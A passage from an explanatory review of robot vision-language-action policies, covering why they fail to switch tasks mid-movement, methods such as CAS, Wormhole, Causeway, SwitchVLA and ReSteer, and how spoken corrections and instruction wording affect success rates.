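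A "stop" command should go directly to the controller, as it does on the wheelchair-mounted arm, so that stopping doesn't depend on how the motor policy interprets the word.

### Real arms, and robots that have finished the old task

Li and colleagues tested only in simulation, but other groups have found the same failure on physical robots in small numbers of trials. Wang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 30 demonstrations of each of four tasks and tried seven changes of task, five times each. The robot followed 42.9% of the changes when they came in the middle of its approach and 14.3% when they came just before the grasp. In the *DERAIL* tests, π0 successfully switched between a red and a blue block in 14 of 40 trials when the instruction changed at step 20, and in 8 of 40 when it changed at step 30.

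In *SwitchVLA*, a different group from the one that ran the soup test (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changed the task while two-armed robots were touching an object. π0 failed every time the task changed, although it did the individual tasks almost perfectly. The test for success was stricter, because the robot also had to deal properly with the first object, and dropping it counted as a failure. The 0% success rate is therefore not directly comparable with the other figures, but a person who interrupts a robot holding a glass would presumably want it to meet the stricter standard.

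Waiting to give the new instruction until the robot has finished the old task doesn't necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues did this in simulation, π0.5 succeeded 25.1% of the time, GR00T N1.5 3.4% and OpenVLA-OFT 2.2%. The robots had no old task left to continue, but their arms had stopped in positions unlike any in the demonstrations of the new task. Success was much lower when the gripper's angle was further from the one the new task needed.

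The committed region is therefore only part of the explanation. When the gripper is above the stove bowl, it is in a state where the instruction made no difference during training, and it is also in an unfamiliar position for starting to fetch the other bowl. The first problem seems to cause the robot to complete the old task, and the second may be more responsible for freezing, but the experiments don't fully separate them. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition is sharper than real data. The region's boundary is gradual because demonstrations will sometimes include an arm that passes over the stove on its way elsewhere.

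### Does the problem affect YAY Robot and Hi Robot?

Li and colleagues argue that a high-level policy cannot solve the problem, because the low-level policy must still respond to its commands. If Hi Robot's high-level policy correctly turns a comment into "pick up the bowl on the cabinet", the arm may continue to the stove anyway. The argument is logically sound, but whether the arm does this depends on how the low-level policy was trained, and neither YAY Robot nor Hi Robot learned only from whole tasks with one instruction each.

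The short labelled segments give the policy a reason to use the words at the boundaries between skills, but less reason in the middle of one. Once the arm is clearly reaching for the tomato, nearly every similar moment in the data will have the command "pick up 1 slice of tomato", so each segment has a small committed region of its own. If that region began after half a second, as it did with the bowls, it would cover most of a skill lasting one to three seconds.

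Corrective movements should help more. YAY Robot's operators recorded commands such as "move to the left" from positions where the robot might otherwise have continued its grasp, so similar images are paired with different commands and movements, as Proposition 1 requires. The small movements that Shi and colleagues extracted from Hi Robot's demonstrations can teach the policy to distinguish left from right near an object, since some operators will have moved left and others right, but they can't teach it to abandon the object and fetch another if no operator did so. Hi Robot's full demonstrations, each paired with one overall instruction, still train the policy to continue.

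Both systems therefore probably respond better to a small adjustment than to a change of target in the middle of a reach, but none of the five switching studies tested this. They measured π0 and π0.5, among other policies, but not YAY Robot's low-level policy, the newer π0.7, or the versions trained for Hi Robot. Hi Robot's published scores cover whole tasks rather than single interruptions.

A test could interrupt an arm's reach at different points, with a person choosing each new command, and measure how often the arm obeys at each point. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of these rates for every VLA alongside its ordinary success rate, since a policy can score perfectly on ordinary tests while ignoring its instruction for most of the movement.

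## What makes a robot switch tasks in mid-movement?

Researchers have tried three ways to make a VLA follow a new instruction when its arm is already heading for the old target: altering the movement that the policy predicts, moving the arm to a position where the policy will start the new task, and retraining the policy on examples of changed instructions. The first two don't change the policy's weights, so an engineer can add them to an existing robot.

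### Pushing the movement away from the old task

Suppose a robot is reaching for a red block when someone asks for the blue one. The policy's next prediction may still point mostly towards the red block, but slightly less so than before. Counterfactual Action Steering (CAS), the method proposed in *DERAIL*, exaggerates this slight difference. It runs the policy twice on the same images, once with the new instruction and once with the competing one, and calculates

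a\* = a + w(a − b)

where a is the action predicted for the new instruction, b is the action predicted for the competing instruction, and w is a weight.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number is movement towards the red block and the second is movement towards the blue one. The new instruction gives (0.8, 0.2) and the competing instruction gives (0.9, 0.0), so the difference is (−0.1, 0.2). With a weight of 2, the corrected action is (0.6, 0.6). The arm was moving four times as fast towards the red block as towards the blue one, and now it moves towards both equally. The simulated experiments used smaller weights, at most 0.6 for any one competing task. A weight of 0.6 would give (0.74, 0.32) here.

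The competing task can be one the robot wasn't doing before. For example, an arm on its way to move a bowl is also on the usual path for putting cream cheese into that bowl. CAS therefore stores the gripper positions from demonstrations of every task the robot might receive. If the gripper is close to another task's stored positions, CAS also runs the policy with that task's instruction and adds another correction, which is larger the closer the gripper is. CAS doesn't change the command to open or close the gripper.

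The table shows the percentage of new tasks that π0 and π0.5 completed. In CALVIN, the arm starts partway along another task's path, and the ranges show how far along.

| Change of instruction | π0 | π0 with CAS | π0.5 | π0.5 with CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, step 10 | 72.2 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| LIBERO-Goal, step 15 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| LIBERO-Goal, step 20 | 30.0 | 37.8 | 52.2 | 62.2 |
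| LIBERO-Goal, step 25 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 34.4 | 44.4 |
| CALVIN, steps 9–15 | 22.1 | 73.8 | 23.3 | 77.1 |
| CALVIN, steps 15–21 | 6.7 | 45.4 | 5.8 | 54.6 |
| CALVIN, steps 21–27 | 0.0 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 14.2 |

CAS helped all five policies in every setting, but some of the gains for late changes were tiny. At step 25, OpenVLA-OFT completed 14 of 90 new tasks with CAS and 11 without it. In the latest CALVIN range, Fast-WAM rose from 0% to 0.4%.

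CAS also helped π0 control a physical arm that had to switch between a red and a blue block. It raised the number of successes from 14 to 28 out of 40 when the instruction changed at step 20, and from 8 to 24 out of 40 when it changed at step 30. The extra runs of the policy made each prediction take 54% longer. For a policy that needs 73 milliseconds per prediction, like Hi Robot's, that would add about 40 milliseconds.

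### Why the push fails deep in the committed region

Li and colleagues got much worse results with nearly the same formula on π0.5 in their two-bowl scene. Their version steers away from the old instruction only, and adjusts the intermediate steps of the policy's calculation instead of the finished action. It worked in 8 or 9 of 20 trials when the instruction changed at step 12, but in at most 1 of 20 at steps 22, 32 and 42. Its overall success rate was 11.2%.

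Their measure ρ, the share of the necessary change of direction that the new instruction produces, helps explain this. Let d be the whole change that the new task requires, and assume for simplicity that the instruction shifts the action in exactly the right direction. Then a = b + ρd, and the formula for CAS becomes

a\* = b + (1 + w)ρd

The arm is fully redirected when (1 + w)ρ = 1, which means w = 1/ρ − 1. If ρ is 0.4, a weight of 1.5 is enough. At step 20, π0.5's ρ was 0.01, which would require a weight of 99. That weight would also multiply any error in the difference between the two predictions by 99. If the two predictions are identical, no weight will help. *DERAIL* shows a case close to this, in which the actions for four different instructions are almost the same.

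The two studies therefore conflict less than their results suggest. In *DERAIL*, the LIBERO tests that used CAS to steer the arm stopped at step 25 and included pairs of tasks with the same object. At step 20, π0.5 still completed about half of the new tasks without help, whereas in the scene with two bowls it had stopped switching altogether. But a low success rate doesn't prove that the signal has gone. In the middle CALVIN range, CAS raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6%, so the predictions must still have differed in a useful direction.

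The choice of competing tasks explains part of the difference, but probably not most of it. In that range, π0 reached 35.4% when CAS steered away from only the old task, compared with 45.4% for the full method. Li and colleagues also tested their version only on π0.5. π0 kept a ρ of around 0.4 in the same scene, so their version might work better on π0, but nobody has tried it.

### Moving the arm to where the new task can start

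If the arm's position determines which task the policy carries out, moving the arm should change the task. Li and colleagues base their method, Wormhole, on this idea. They also prove that in a state that occurs only in demonstrations of the new task, an ideally trained policy will carry out that task even if it ignores the instruction.

When the instruction changes, Wormhole works as follows:

1. It looks up successful runs of the new task and keeps the arm positions from at least ten steps before the gripper closed.
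2. For each position, it estimates the time to finish the task, which is the time to get there plus the time that the stored run still needed.
3. It samples 16 ways in which the policy might continue the old task. It then uses optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, to choose a target from the stored positions.
4. A scripted controller opens the gripper, lifts the arm, moves it across and lowers it to within two centimetres of the target. The policy then takes over with the new instruction.

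Li and colleagues tested 160 instruction changes per policy in the committed region. Wormhole succeeded in 93.1% of them with both π0 and π0.5. A much simpler method, which returns the arm to its starting pose and begins the new task from there, succeeded in 83.8% with π0 and 90.0% with π0.5. The difference was statistically significant only for π0. On π0.5, discarding the old action chunk, increasing attention to the new words and steering away from the old instruction each succeeded in at most 11.2%. Nudging the arm toward the new task without taking it all the way to a stored position succeeded in at most 33.1%.

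The optimal transport made no measurable difference. The target it chose was within half a millimetre of a simple weighted average of the stored positions, and going to the nearest suitable position worked just as well. Success depended on where the arm ended up. Across all the methods, π0.5 completed the new task in 87.7% of trials when it took over within three centimetres of that task's usual approach, and in 3.4% when it took over more than 15 centimetres away. The stage of the task also mattered. When Wormhole could choose positions from after the grasp, it brought an empty gripper to places where the robot should have been carrying a bowl, and the robot froze in 98.8% of trials.

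Returning to the start did better than Wormhole in some other scenes. In six LIBERO-Goal pairs with different objects, it succeeded in 97.9% of π0.5's trials at step 20, compared with 70.8% for Wormhole. At step 40 the two were nearly equal, at 89.6% and 91.7%. In some of Wormhole's failures, the arm stopped short of a target near a drawer. In others, the arm was already close to the new task's usual path, so Wormhole didn't move it, and the policy froze.

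The robot moves more smoothly with Wormhole than when it returns to the start, with about a fifth as much change in its action at the switch. Wormhole isn't noticeably faster, though. With π0.5, both methods took about seven seconds from the change of instruction to the end of the new task. Returning to the start needs no stored runs, so it is sensible to try first.

### When a task is out of reach from the current position

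Wang and colleagues use the term "task island" for a state from which a policy can't begin a task that it can do reliably from the usual starting position. To find such states, they stopped OpenVLA-OFT at various points and tried all ten LIBERO-Goal instructions from each. At the start, the arm could reach the right object for every instruction. Near the grasp, only one instruction worked from some positions. During one drawer task, the number of instructions that worked fell from ten to two and then rose to four as the arm kept moving, so it depends on the arm's position rather than on how long the arm has been moving.

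Their method, Causeway, takes the arm back to a pose from the new task's demonstrations. Unlike Wormhole, it makes the policy itself produce the return movement, by adjusting the numbers inside the network while it calculates an action. Let m be the total movement that the policy predicts and u the direction from the gripper to the chosen pose. Causeway finds the internal change that most increases

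J = m · u

and adds a fixed amount of it. Similar calculations turn the wrist and open the gripper. The pose doesn't have to be exact, since the policies tolerated position errors of about three centimetres and tilts of about 20 degrees.

In simulation, Wang and colleagues changed the instruction at step 30, at step 60 or after the first task was complete. Over 71 pairs of tasks with different objects, Causeway raised average success from 26.0% to 61.6% for π0.5, from 3.4% to 64.5% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 9.9% to 47.5% for GR00T N1.5. Steering by the difference between two instructions again raised it only slightly, to 27.6%, 7.0% and 10.3%.

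With Causeway, a physical arm running π0.5 succeeded in all 35 trials when the instruction changed during the approach, in 33 of 35 when it changed just before the grasp, and in 29 of 35 when it changed after the first task. Without Causeway, the arm succeeded in 15, 5 and 6 trials, respectively.

It's less clear that the policy should produce the return movement. With OpenVLA-OFT, Causeway reached 64.5%. An ordinary controller that turned the wrist before moving the arm reached 73.7%, though a simpler controller reached only 47.2%. Causeway also needs access to the network's internals, and each prediction takes 2.5 to 2.8 times as long during the return. An engineer who can already drive the arm to a chosen pose may have little reason to use Causeway.

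### Making switching examples from ordinary demonstrations

People could record examples of switching by teleoperation, but the number of possible switches grows quickly with the number of tasks. Twenty tasks have 380 ordered pairs, so 200 recordings per pair would mean 76,000 demonstrations.

SwitchVLA, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, creates the examples from ordinary demonstrations instead. It takes a moment from a recording, pairs it with an instruction and chooses the movement to teach:

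- *Forward*: if the instruction matches the recording, the policy learns the movements that came next.
- *Rollback*: if the instruction is for another task and the gripper is touching an object, the policy learns the preceding movements in reverse, which puts the object back.
- *Advance*: if the instruction is for another task and the gripper is touching nothing, the policy learns to move in a straight line, measured in joint positions, to the new task's average starting pose.

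At run time, the policy receives the current instruction, the previous one, and an estimate of whether the gripper was touching something. GPT-4o produced the contact labels for training from wrist-camera images, with help from the gripper's readings. People checked a sample of the labels and found that 80.7% were correct, which was evidently good enough for training.

On LIBERO-Goal, SwitchVLA completed 93.5% of switches before contact, 50.9% during contact and 68.7% after the first task, while π0 completed 40.7%, 8.3% and 10.2%. SwitchVLA handled switches during contact better on physical robots, succeeding in 95.1% and 96.5% of them at two workstations, where π0 always failed.

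The researchers also recorded 200 teleoperated switches for one pair of tasks. With this training data, a basic version of the policy went from 0% to 91.7% success on switches during contact, while SwitchVLA reached 100% without it. Recorded switches work, and SwitchVLA's main advantage is that it doesn't need them.

Reversing a movement doesn't always undo its effects. A robot can put back a box of biscuits this way, but not a scoop of nuts it has already poured.

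### Training where the instruction has least effect

ReSteer, by Chen and colleagues, looks for the states in which a policy most needs such examples. For each state s, it estimates

I(A; L | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | s, L)

where A is the action, L is the instruction and H is entropy, a measure of how much the predicted actions vary. The first term covers the actions for all instructions together, and the second covers those for one instruction at a time. If the two are almost equal, the instruction makes almost no difference to the action.

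From these states, ReSteer draws a straight path to a nearby state at the same stage (before the grasp, carrying or placing) of another task's demonstration. The policy trains on this path and the rest of the new task. It then attempts more switches and trains again on the successful ones. On LIBERO-Goal, the generated paths raised π0.5's average switching success by about 9 percentage points, and the whole process raised it by 10 or 11.

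Chen and colleagues skipped the practice stage on their physical arm, but adding the generated paths to the ordinary demonstrations still raised its success rate from 33% to 73%, or from 40% to 84% going by the individual results in their table. Searching for the best states may matter less. For a switch from closing the oven to putting a bowl in the sink, choosing states by this measure gave 80% success and choosing them at random gave 75%. A high value on it also doesn't guarantee success, since an instruction can change the action in the wrong way.

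### Learning from successful switches

CAS can also produce training data. *DERAIL* collected successful runs with CAS steering the arm, trained the policy on the part after the switch, and then tested it without CAS. At step 25 in LIBERO-Goal, π0.5's success rate rose from 34.4% to 52.2%. Training on the same number of successful runs collected without CAS raised it to 48.9%, so most of that gain came from training on switches. Steering mattered much more in the earliest CALVIN range, where success rose from 23.3% to 57.1% with CAS runs and to 32.5% with runs collected without CAS.

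A second round of training, with data from switches at step 40, helped further. When the instruction changed at step 60, π0.5 succeeded in 17.8% of trials before any of this training, 28.9% after one round and 37.8% after two. Step 60 is much later than the switches in the training data, so the policy had learned to recover at more than the moments it was trained on. ReSteer reached 30.0% in the same test, but the researchers behind the competing method had adapted it.

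Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training data can solve the problem. In their scene with two bowls, a scripted controller moved the arm above the newly requested bowl, using the bowl's position from the simulator, and π0.5 completed the task. They then used ordinary imitation learning to train π0.5 on 596 successful runs, most of which included a switch. Its success in the committed region rose from 1.2% to 87.5%.

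A more complex design passed the instruction through a single component that learned to locate the named bowl. It reached 92.1% with π0.5, but with π0 it did worse than ordinary imitation learning. Li and colleagues tested all of this on only one pair of tasks.

### Stored tasks and objects already in the gripper

The methods place different demands on the engineer, and they treat a held object differently.

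| Method | What it needs | What happens to an object in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| CAS | Demonstrations of all the tasks that might compete, or only the old instruction in a simpler version | No special handling |
| Return to start | A starting pose | The robot drops it |
| Wormhole | Successful runs of the new task in the same workspace | The robot drops it |
| Causeway | Demonstrations of the new task and access to the network | The robot releases it, unless the new task uses it |
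| SwitchVLA | Demonstrations with contact labels, and training | The robot reverses its movements to put it back |
| ReSteer | Demonstrations of each task, and retraining | In one test, the robot carried it to a new destination |

Most of these methods assume that the new task is already in a stored collection. A person at home might say "put it next to the vase", and the collection may have no demonstration of that. A two-level system could reduce this problem because its high-level policy turns many sentences into a smaller number of atomic commands. An engineer could then store examples for each command. None of these five studies tested this combination.

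Dropping a held object is a more immediate concern. When the instruction changed after the robot had grasped a bowl, Wormhole still completed the new task in 86.2% of trials with π0.5 and 91.2% with π0, but it dropped the first bowl before doing so. The LIBERO benchmark doesn't penalize this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a physical robot would need a separate step to put the object down. Someone who says "that's not trash" when a robot picks up a bowl of soup will care more about the robot putting the bowl down safely than about how quickly it starts the next task.

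### Why the percentages don't give a ranking

SwitchVLA counted a dropped object as a failure, so its 50.9% success rate during contact isn't necessarily worse than Wormhole's 86.2%. The studies also used different pairs of tasks. Without any help, π0.5 completed 52.2% of switches at step 20 of LIBERO-Goal in *DERAIL*, which used all 90 pairs, and 25.0% in the tests by Li and colleagues, which used six pairs with different objects.

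Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. Li et al. and Wang et al. both found that moving the arm to a suitable position worked far better than amplifying the effect of the new instruction. However, neither group tested CAS itself, and *DERAIL* didn't include a return to the starting pose.

The amount of physical testing also varies widely. SwitchVLA had 864 trials of switches between pairs of tasks, Causeway had 105 and CAS had 80, while Wormhole has run only in simulation. All of these trials used tasks that the policies had already learned. A good baseline for an arm with free space around it would be to put down whatever it is holding, return to the start and begin the new task. No study has compared all of these methods with that baseline.

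## Which mistakes can a spoken correction fix?

A robot often does the right task badly. For example, its gripper may close a few centimetres too high, or it may hold a carrot by the wrong end. Park and colleagues distinguish what-level instructions, which specify the task itself ("put the carrot on the plate"), from how-level instructions, which specify how to carry it out ("grasp the carrot by its green end"). Asking for the fork instead of the spoon changes the what-level instruction, while "a bit to the left" is a how-level instruction.

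An accurate how-level instruction adds information that the task and the images don't already provide. In symbols,

I(A\*; H | O, W) > 0

where A\* is an action that accomplishes the task, O is what the robot observes, W is the what-level instruction and H is the how-level one. I is mutual information, the measure that ReSteer also used. A policy that uses this information should succeed more often with an accurate how-level instruction, or at least no less often. Most current VLAs do worse.

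### Running the same failure again

Park and colleagues tested five VLAs, including π0, on four short pick-and-place tasks in SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces real robot test setups. For each failed episode, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used the video and a timeline of the gripper's movements to write a correction of one or two sentences, such as an instruction to move the gripper further right before closing it. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand. The robot could have carried out all of them, and Gemini had identified the real cause of the failure in 44.

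They then reran each failed episode from the same starting scene in three ways:

- *With a new random seed and no correction.* The seed determines the random noise in the policy's predictions, so a second attempt may succeed by luck. Without this control, a lucky attempt would look like a successful correction.
- *With the correction.* The researchers added it to the task instruction and kept the original seed, so that the advice applied to the behaviour that had failed.
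- *With the correction reversed.* "Right" became "left", for example, and "before" became "after". If this version works as well as the accurate one, the policy isn't benefiting from what the sentence means.

The table shows the percentage of failed episodes that succeeded when rerun.

| Policies | Failed episodes | New seed | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
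| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

For the general VLAs, a correction helped less than half as much as trying again. It helped barely more than the opposite advice, and that difference was not statistically significant for any of the five policies.

The extra text alone doesn't explain why corrections did worse than retries. When the researchers added a neutral sentence asking the robot to follow the instruction and succeed, the five policies recovered 19.7% of failures, close to the 20.9% for a new seed. The choice of seed doesn't explain it either, since corrections with the new seed recovered only 10.8%. The robot received each correction before it started moving, although the advice might concern a later moment. This timing doesn't explain the difference, because corrections also did worse in the nearly half of failures where the mistake began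 at the first step.

Corrections during the task didn't help either. A smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, checked the robot's progress every eight steps. When it gave a correction only after detecting a failure, the general VLAs' success rate was 68.2%, compared with 69.4% without it, a difference within the margin of error. When it gave a new how-level instruction at every check, the rate fell to 56.5%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of that advice was probably wrong, so these results are weaker evidence than the reruns.

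### Learning what "left" means

Park and colleagues suspected the training data, in which one sentence covers a whole demonstration. They divided 43,771 demonstrations into segments and had GPT-5.4 mini write an instruction for each segment, based on existing labels of the robot's movements. This produced 272,662 instructions, such as one to move down over a spoon until the gripper is at grasping height. They trained the five VLAs on these instructions, and trained a control version of each VLA on the original instructions alone.

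The test of whether the robot followed a correction compared its path under the accurate correction with its path under the reversed one. If the correction mentioned "right", for example, the gripper should end up further right under the accurate version. A policy that ignored the words would pass this test about half the time.

| Training instructions | Followed the stated direction | Success without help | Failures recovered with a new seed | Failures recovered with a correction |
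|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 52.7% | 50.9% | 13.1% | 5.9% |
| With segment instructions | 84.4% | 52.8% | 14.4% | 12.1% |

With the new instructions, the policies learned to move in the stated direction without any new demonstrations. The instructions also removed most of the harm that corrections had done. But a correction still helped no more than another attempt with a new seed, except with InternVLA-M1, where the correction's advantage was not statistically significant.

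π0 shows how a robot can follow a correction and still fail. After the new training it moved in the stated direction in 89.3% of episodes. Its paths under the accurate and reversed corrections differed by a median of 4.3 centimetres, the most of any policy. Yet it recovered only 11.9% of failures with corrections, compared with 21.8% with a new seed. "Move right" doesn't specify a distance, and four centimetres in the right direction can miss a spoon handle as easily as none. Park and colleagues also point out that robots can often complete these tasks without using the instruction, so the success rate is a poor measure of obedience.

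### Tasks that only the instruction explains

So they built SIMPLER-IN, three tasks in which the robot can't see what it needs to do differently. In the Path task, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction tells the robot which side is open. In Grasp, the instruction names the end of the carrot to hold, and in Place, it names the half of a towel where a spoon should go. A scripted controller completed all three tasks, confirming that they were possible.

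Each of the 15 models (five public, five control and five retrained) attempted every task 24 times. In Path, the robot moved the carrot to the plate in 52 of 360 attempts, and in all 52 the gripper passed over the barrier instead of going around it. In the other two tasks, a robot that ignored the instruction would still follow it by chance in about half of its successes. The retrained models followed it in 35.3% of their successes in Grasp and 44.4% in Place, so they did no better than chance.

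The policies learned words such as "left" and "down" but not phrases such as "by the green end", probably because of what the training sentences contained. About 84% of them mentioned a direction of movement, but very few mentioned the side from which to approach an object, which part of it to hold or which part of a surface to use.

Broader training data may solve this. *FineVLA* (2026) describes a policy trained on a mixture of ordinary task instructions and detailed descriptions of 47,159 recorded robot movements. On a physical robot, its compliance was 23 points higher for instructions about pose and 18 points higher for instructions about the direction of approach than with training on task instructions alone. The best mixture had between one and two ordinary instructions for each detailed one. *ExecVLA* (2026) describes a policy that represents the goal separately from how to reach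 it, and reports more reliable compliance in simulation and on a physical robot. VLAs in general therefore seem capable of following how-level instructions.

Park and colleagues tested only one simulated arm on short tasks, with one training dataset and corrections written by a model. People might give better corrections, but these would hardly have helped the original models, which moved in the stated direction only 53.5% of the time, whether or not that direction was right.

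### Four kinds of failure

A correction can also reach the arm without passing through the policy's language input. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used this approach in their system CorrectVLA, described in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*. They first asked which failures the system could possibly correct.

The researchers ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks whose instructions neither model had seen in its LIBERO training. One annotator labelled each instruction that led to a failure. The percentages are shares of those instructions, not of failed attempts.

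| Failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | 47% | 50% | Asked for the middle bowl in a row, the robot takes the one in the middle of the camera image |
| Perception failure | 25% | 22% | Asked for the milk, it takes a can |
| Execution misalignment | 23% | 22% | It reaches the right object but grasps too high or pushes too weakly |
| Multi-step planning | 5% | 7% | It completes the first step and abandons the second |

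CorrectVLA can only add a movement to those the policy already produces. This can fix a misaligned grasp, because the robot already has the right target and plan and only needs to move further, harder or at a different moment. But adding two centimetres of downward movement won't make the robot choose a different bowl or fill in the missing second half of a plan.

By this count, such a correction could fix fewer than a quarter of the failing instructions. The share is probably higher for familiar tasks. In the LIBERO tasks that π0.5 had trained on, Kwon and colleagues wrote corrections only for execution misalignment and recovered 65 of 139 failures. Tasks with this problem therefore accounted for at least 47% of the failed attempts.

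### From a sentence to a temporary push

With CorrectVLA, a person watches a failed attempt and then writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini converts it into four values:

(z, −1, more, [1.0, 2.0])

These are the vertical axis, the downward direction, a rough size, and the start and end times in seconds. "Slightly" corresponds to 0.3–0.5 of the largest movement the controller allows in one step, "more" to 0.5–0.8 and "much" to 0.8–1.0. GPT-5 mini picks a number in the range, so the person never has to specify one. On the next attempt, the system calculates

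a′ = a + wφ(t)

where a is the policy's own vertical movement, w is the chosen size with its sign, and φ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 within the time window.

This example assumes that w = −0.6, that φ peaks halfway through the window, and that the policy's own movement is −0.1 throughout. The arm starts at a speed of −0.1, reaches −0.4 at 1.25 seconds and −0.7 at 1.5 seconds, and returns to −0.1 at 2 seconds. From then on, the policy controls the arm alone, starting from a lower position. The correction only has to bring the arm to a position from which the policy can complete the task.

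The policy never receives the sentence, so it can't misread or ignore it. But the correction comes too late for the attempt that prompted it. In one example, π0.5 got stuck at a drawer while trying to put a bowl inside, and the correction that freed it applied during the first half-second of the next attempt, before anyone could have noticed the problem and spoken.

### What the push recovered

In simulation, Kwon and colleagues applied the corrections only to attempts that had failed. On familiar tasks, the corrections recovered 65 failures, raising π0.5's success rate from 93.1% to 96.3%. On LIBERO-90, they recovered 33 of 328 failures, raising the success rate from 27.1% to 34.4%. A correction worked best when the robot failed in the same way every time. It recovered 9 of 10 failed attempts to put a black bowl in the top drawer, but did worst on closing that drawer, where each failure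 was different.

The physical tests used an xArm7, an industrial-style arm, running π0.5. The robot began to miss its grasps after the researchers moved its base. For each failing set of ten trials, they wrote one correction and applied it to every trial in the set. Writing each correction took 40 to 80 seconds.

| Task after moving the robot | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
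| Pick and place, familiar object, first condition | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick and place, familiar object, second condition | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The physical results are more convincing than the simulated ones because the simulation didn't include retries without a correction. Some of the 65 simulated recoveries may therefore have been luck, and the reruns by Park and colleagues show how common lucky recoveries can be. The physical robot's rise from 2 to 24 successes in 30 trials is too large to be luck. However, the researchers wrote all the corrections themselves and knew how the system would interpret "slightly" and "more".

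GPT-5 mini also tried to write corrections in the same format, using the same videos. It recovered none of the failures in simulation, even with up to ten attempts at each. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the person contributed a good sense of how large the error was and when it happened. They tested only one small model with a simple prompt. However, they cite a separate test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and misjudged lift heights, approach angles and the timing of corrections, even when it appeared to understand the task.

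*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) gives similar examples from a system that writes robot policies from instructions. When a faulty depth estimate made the gripper release an object too far above a surface, a person could see the gap immediately, while a VLM had difficulty detecting it from camera images. People also contributed knowledge that wasn't visible, such as the need to close the gripper slowly so a baseball wouldn't slip.

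### When a good correction makes the robot worse

A correction that rescues failed attempts can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. Kwon and colleagues express the overall change in the success rate as

Δ = pρ − (1 − p)β

where p is the failure rate without the correction, ρ is the share of those failures that it recovers, and β is the share of successes that it breaks.

They tested this with a task in which π0.5 puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door. The robot succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts and failed in 9. The correction, a small push forward and down lasting 0.2 seconds, rescued 5 of the 9 failures. When they applied it to every attempt, it also broke 8 of the 41 successes. This gives p = 9/50, ρ = 5/9 and β = 8/41, so

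Δ = (9/50)(5/9) − (41/50)(8/41) = 5/50 − 8/50 = −3/50

The success rate fell from 82% to 76%. If the researchers had applied the correction only after failures, as in their main simulated tests, they would have counted 46 successes, or 92%. The simulated results therefore show what a correction can achieve when someone can reset the scene and already knows that the robot has failed.

A correction is worth repeating when Δ is positive, which happens when p/(1 − p) is greater than β/ρ. With the microwave's values, β/ρ is about 0.35, so the same correction would have a net benefit only for a robot that failed more than 26% of the time. This helps explain why correction worked on the physical arm, which failed nearly every trial in most sets before the correction and so had few successes to lose.

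A person correcting a robot live can avoid some of this harm by staying silent when the robot is doing well. But they have to predict when it will fail, and people sometimes mistake correct behaviour for an error, as they did with the coffee-making robot.

### One word can decide the outcome

When a correction goes through the policy's language input, its exact wording can matter as much as its meaning. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in every trial when the instruction was "switch on the stove" or "fire up the stove", but in only 6% of trials when it was "turn on the stove" and 2% when it was "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's success rate by 56 percentage points in another task, and changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's by 44.

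Watts and Cui searched for such contrasts among hundreds of pairs of phrases, so these are extreme cases. But success rates were also lower with ordinary requests. Watts and Cui showed people videos of 12 tasks and asked how they would request each one from a child, an adult or a robot. π0 succeeded 23.0% of the time with the 363 different phrases collected, compared with 36.1% with the benchmark's own instructions. This version of π0 had already trained on rephrased instructions to make it less sensitive to wording.

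Their remedy leaves the policy unchanged. They scored thousands of phrases with π0 and had a language model turn the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never replacing it with "dish". Another model then rewrote each new instruction to follow these rules. When Claude did the rewriting, success on people's own phrases rose from 23% to about 28%, a relative increase of 21.7%. On deliberately convoluted phrases, it rose by 26%.

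The tests took place in simulation and covered initial instructions, not corrections. Rewriting took about 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the model, which is too long when an arm is already moving. A system could prepare reworded versions of common corrections in advance. Without something like this, a person whose correction fails can't tell whether the robot is unable to make the movement or would have made it with a different word.

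### Policies that accept more kinds of command

In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), a separate group from ReSteer's, trained VLAs to accept corrections in several forms. They started with a dataset of about 38,000 task labels and used other models to generate nearly two million commands for the same recordings. A command might name a subtask ("reach for the carrot"), a motion ("move left"), a point in the camera image, or a path through several points.

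Subtask commands alone are not enough to fix some mistakes. In one example, a VLM was directing a robot to put a screw on a plate, but the low-level policy didn't recognize the screw. After the command "grasp the screw", the robot picked up a corn cob. The VLM detected the mistake and commanded the robot to release the corn, but could then only repeat "grasp the screw". The robot picked up the corn again, and later a mushroom. A command to move up and left, or to pick up the object at a particular point, would probably have worked, because neither depends on the word "screw".

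On a set of multi-step tasks with a physical arm, a VLM completed 64% of the steps on average when it could use only subtask commands, and 84% when it had a wider choice of commands. For the screw, completion rose from 30% to 80%. The VLM also had a record of its earlier commands and their results, so it could try another kind of command when one failed.

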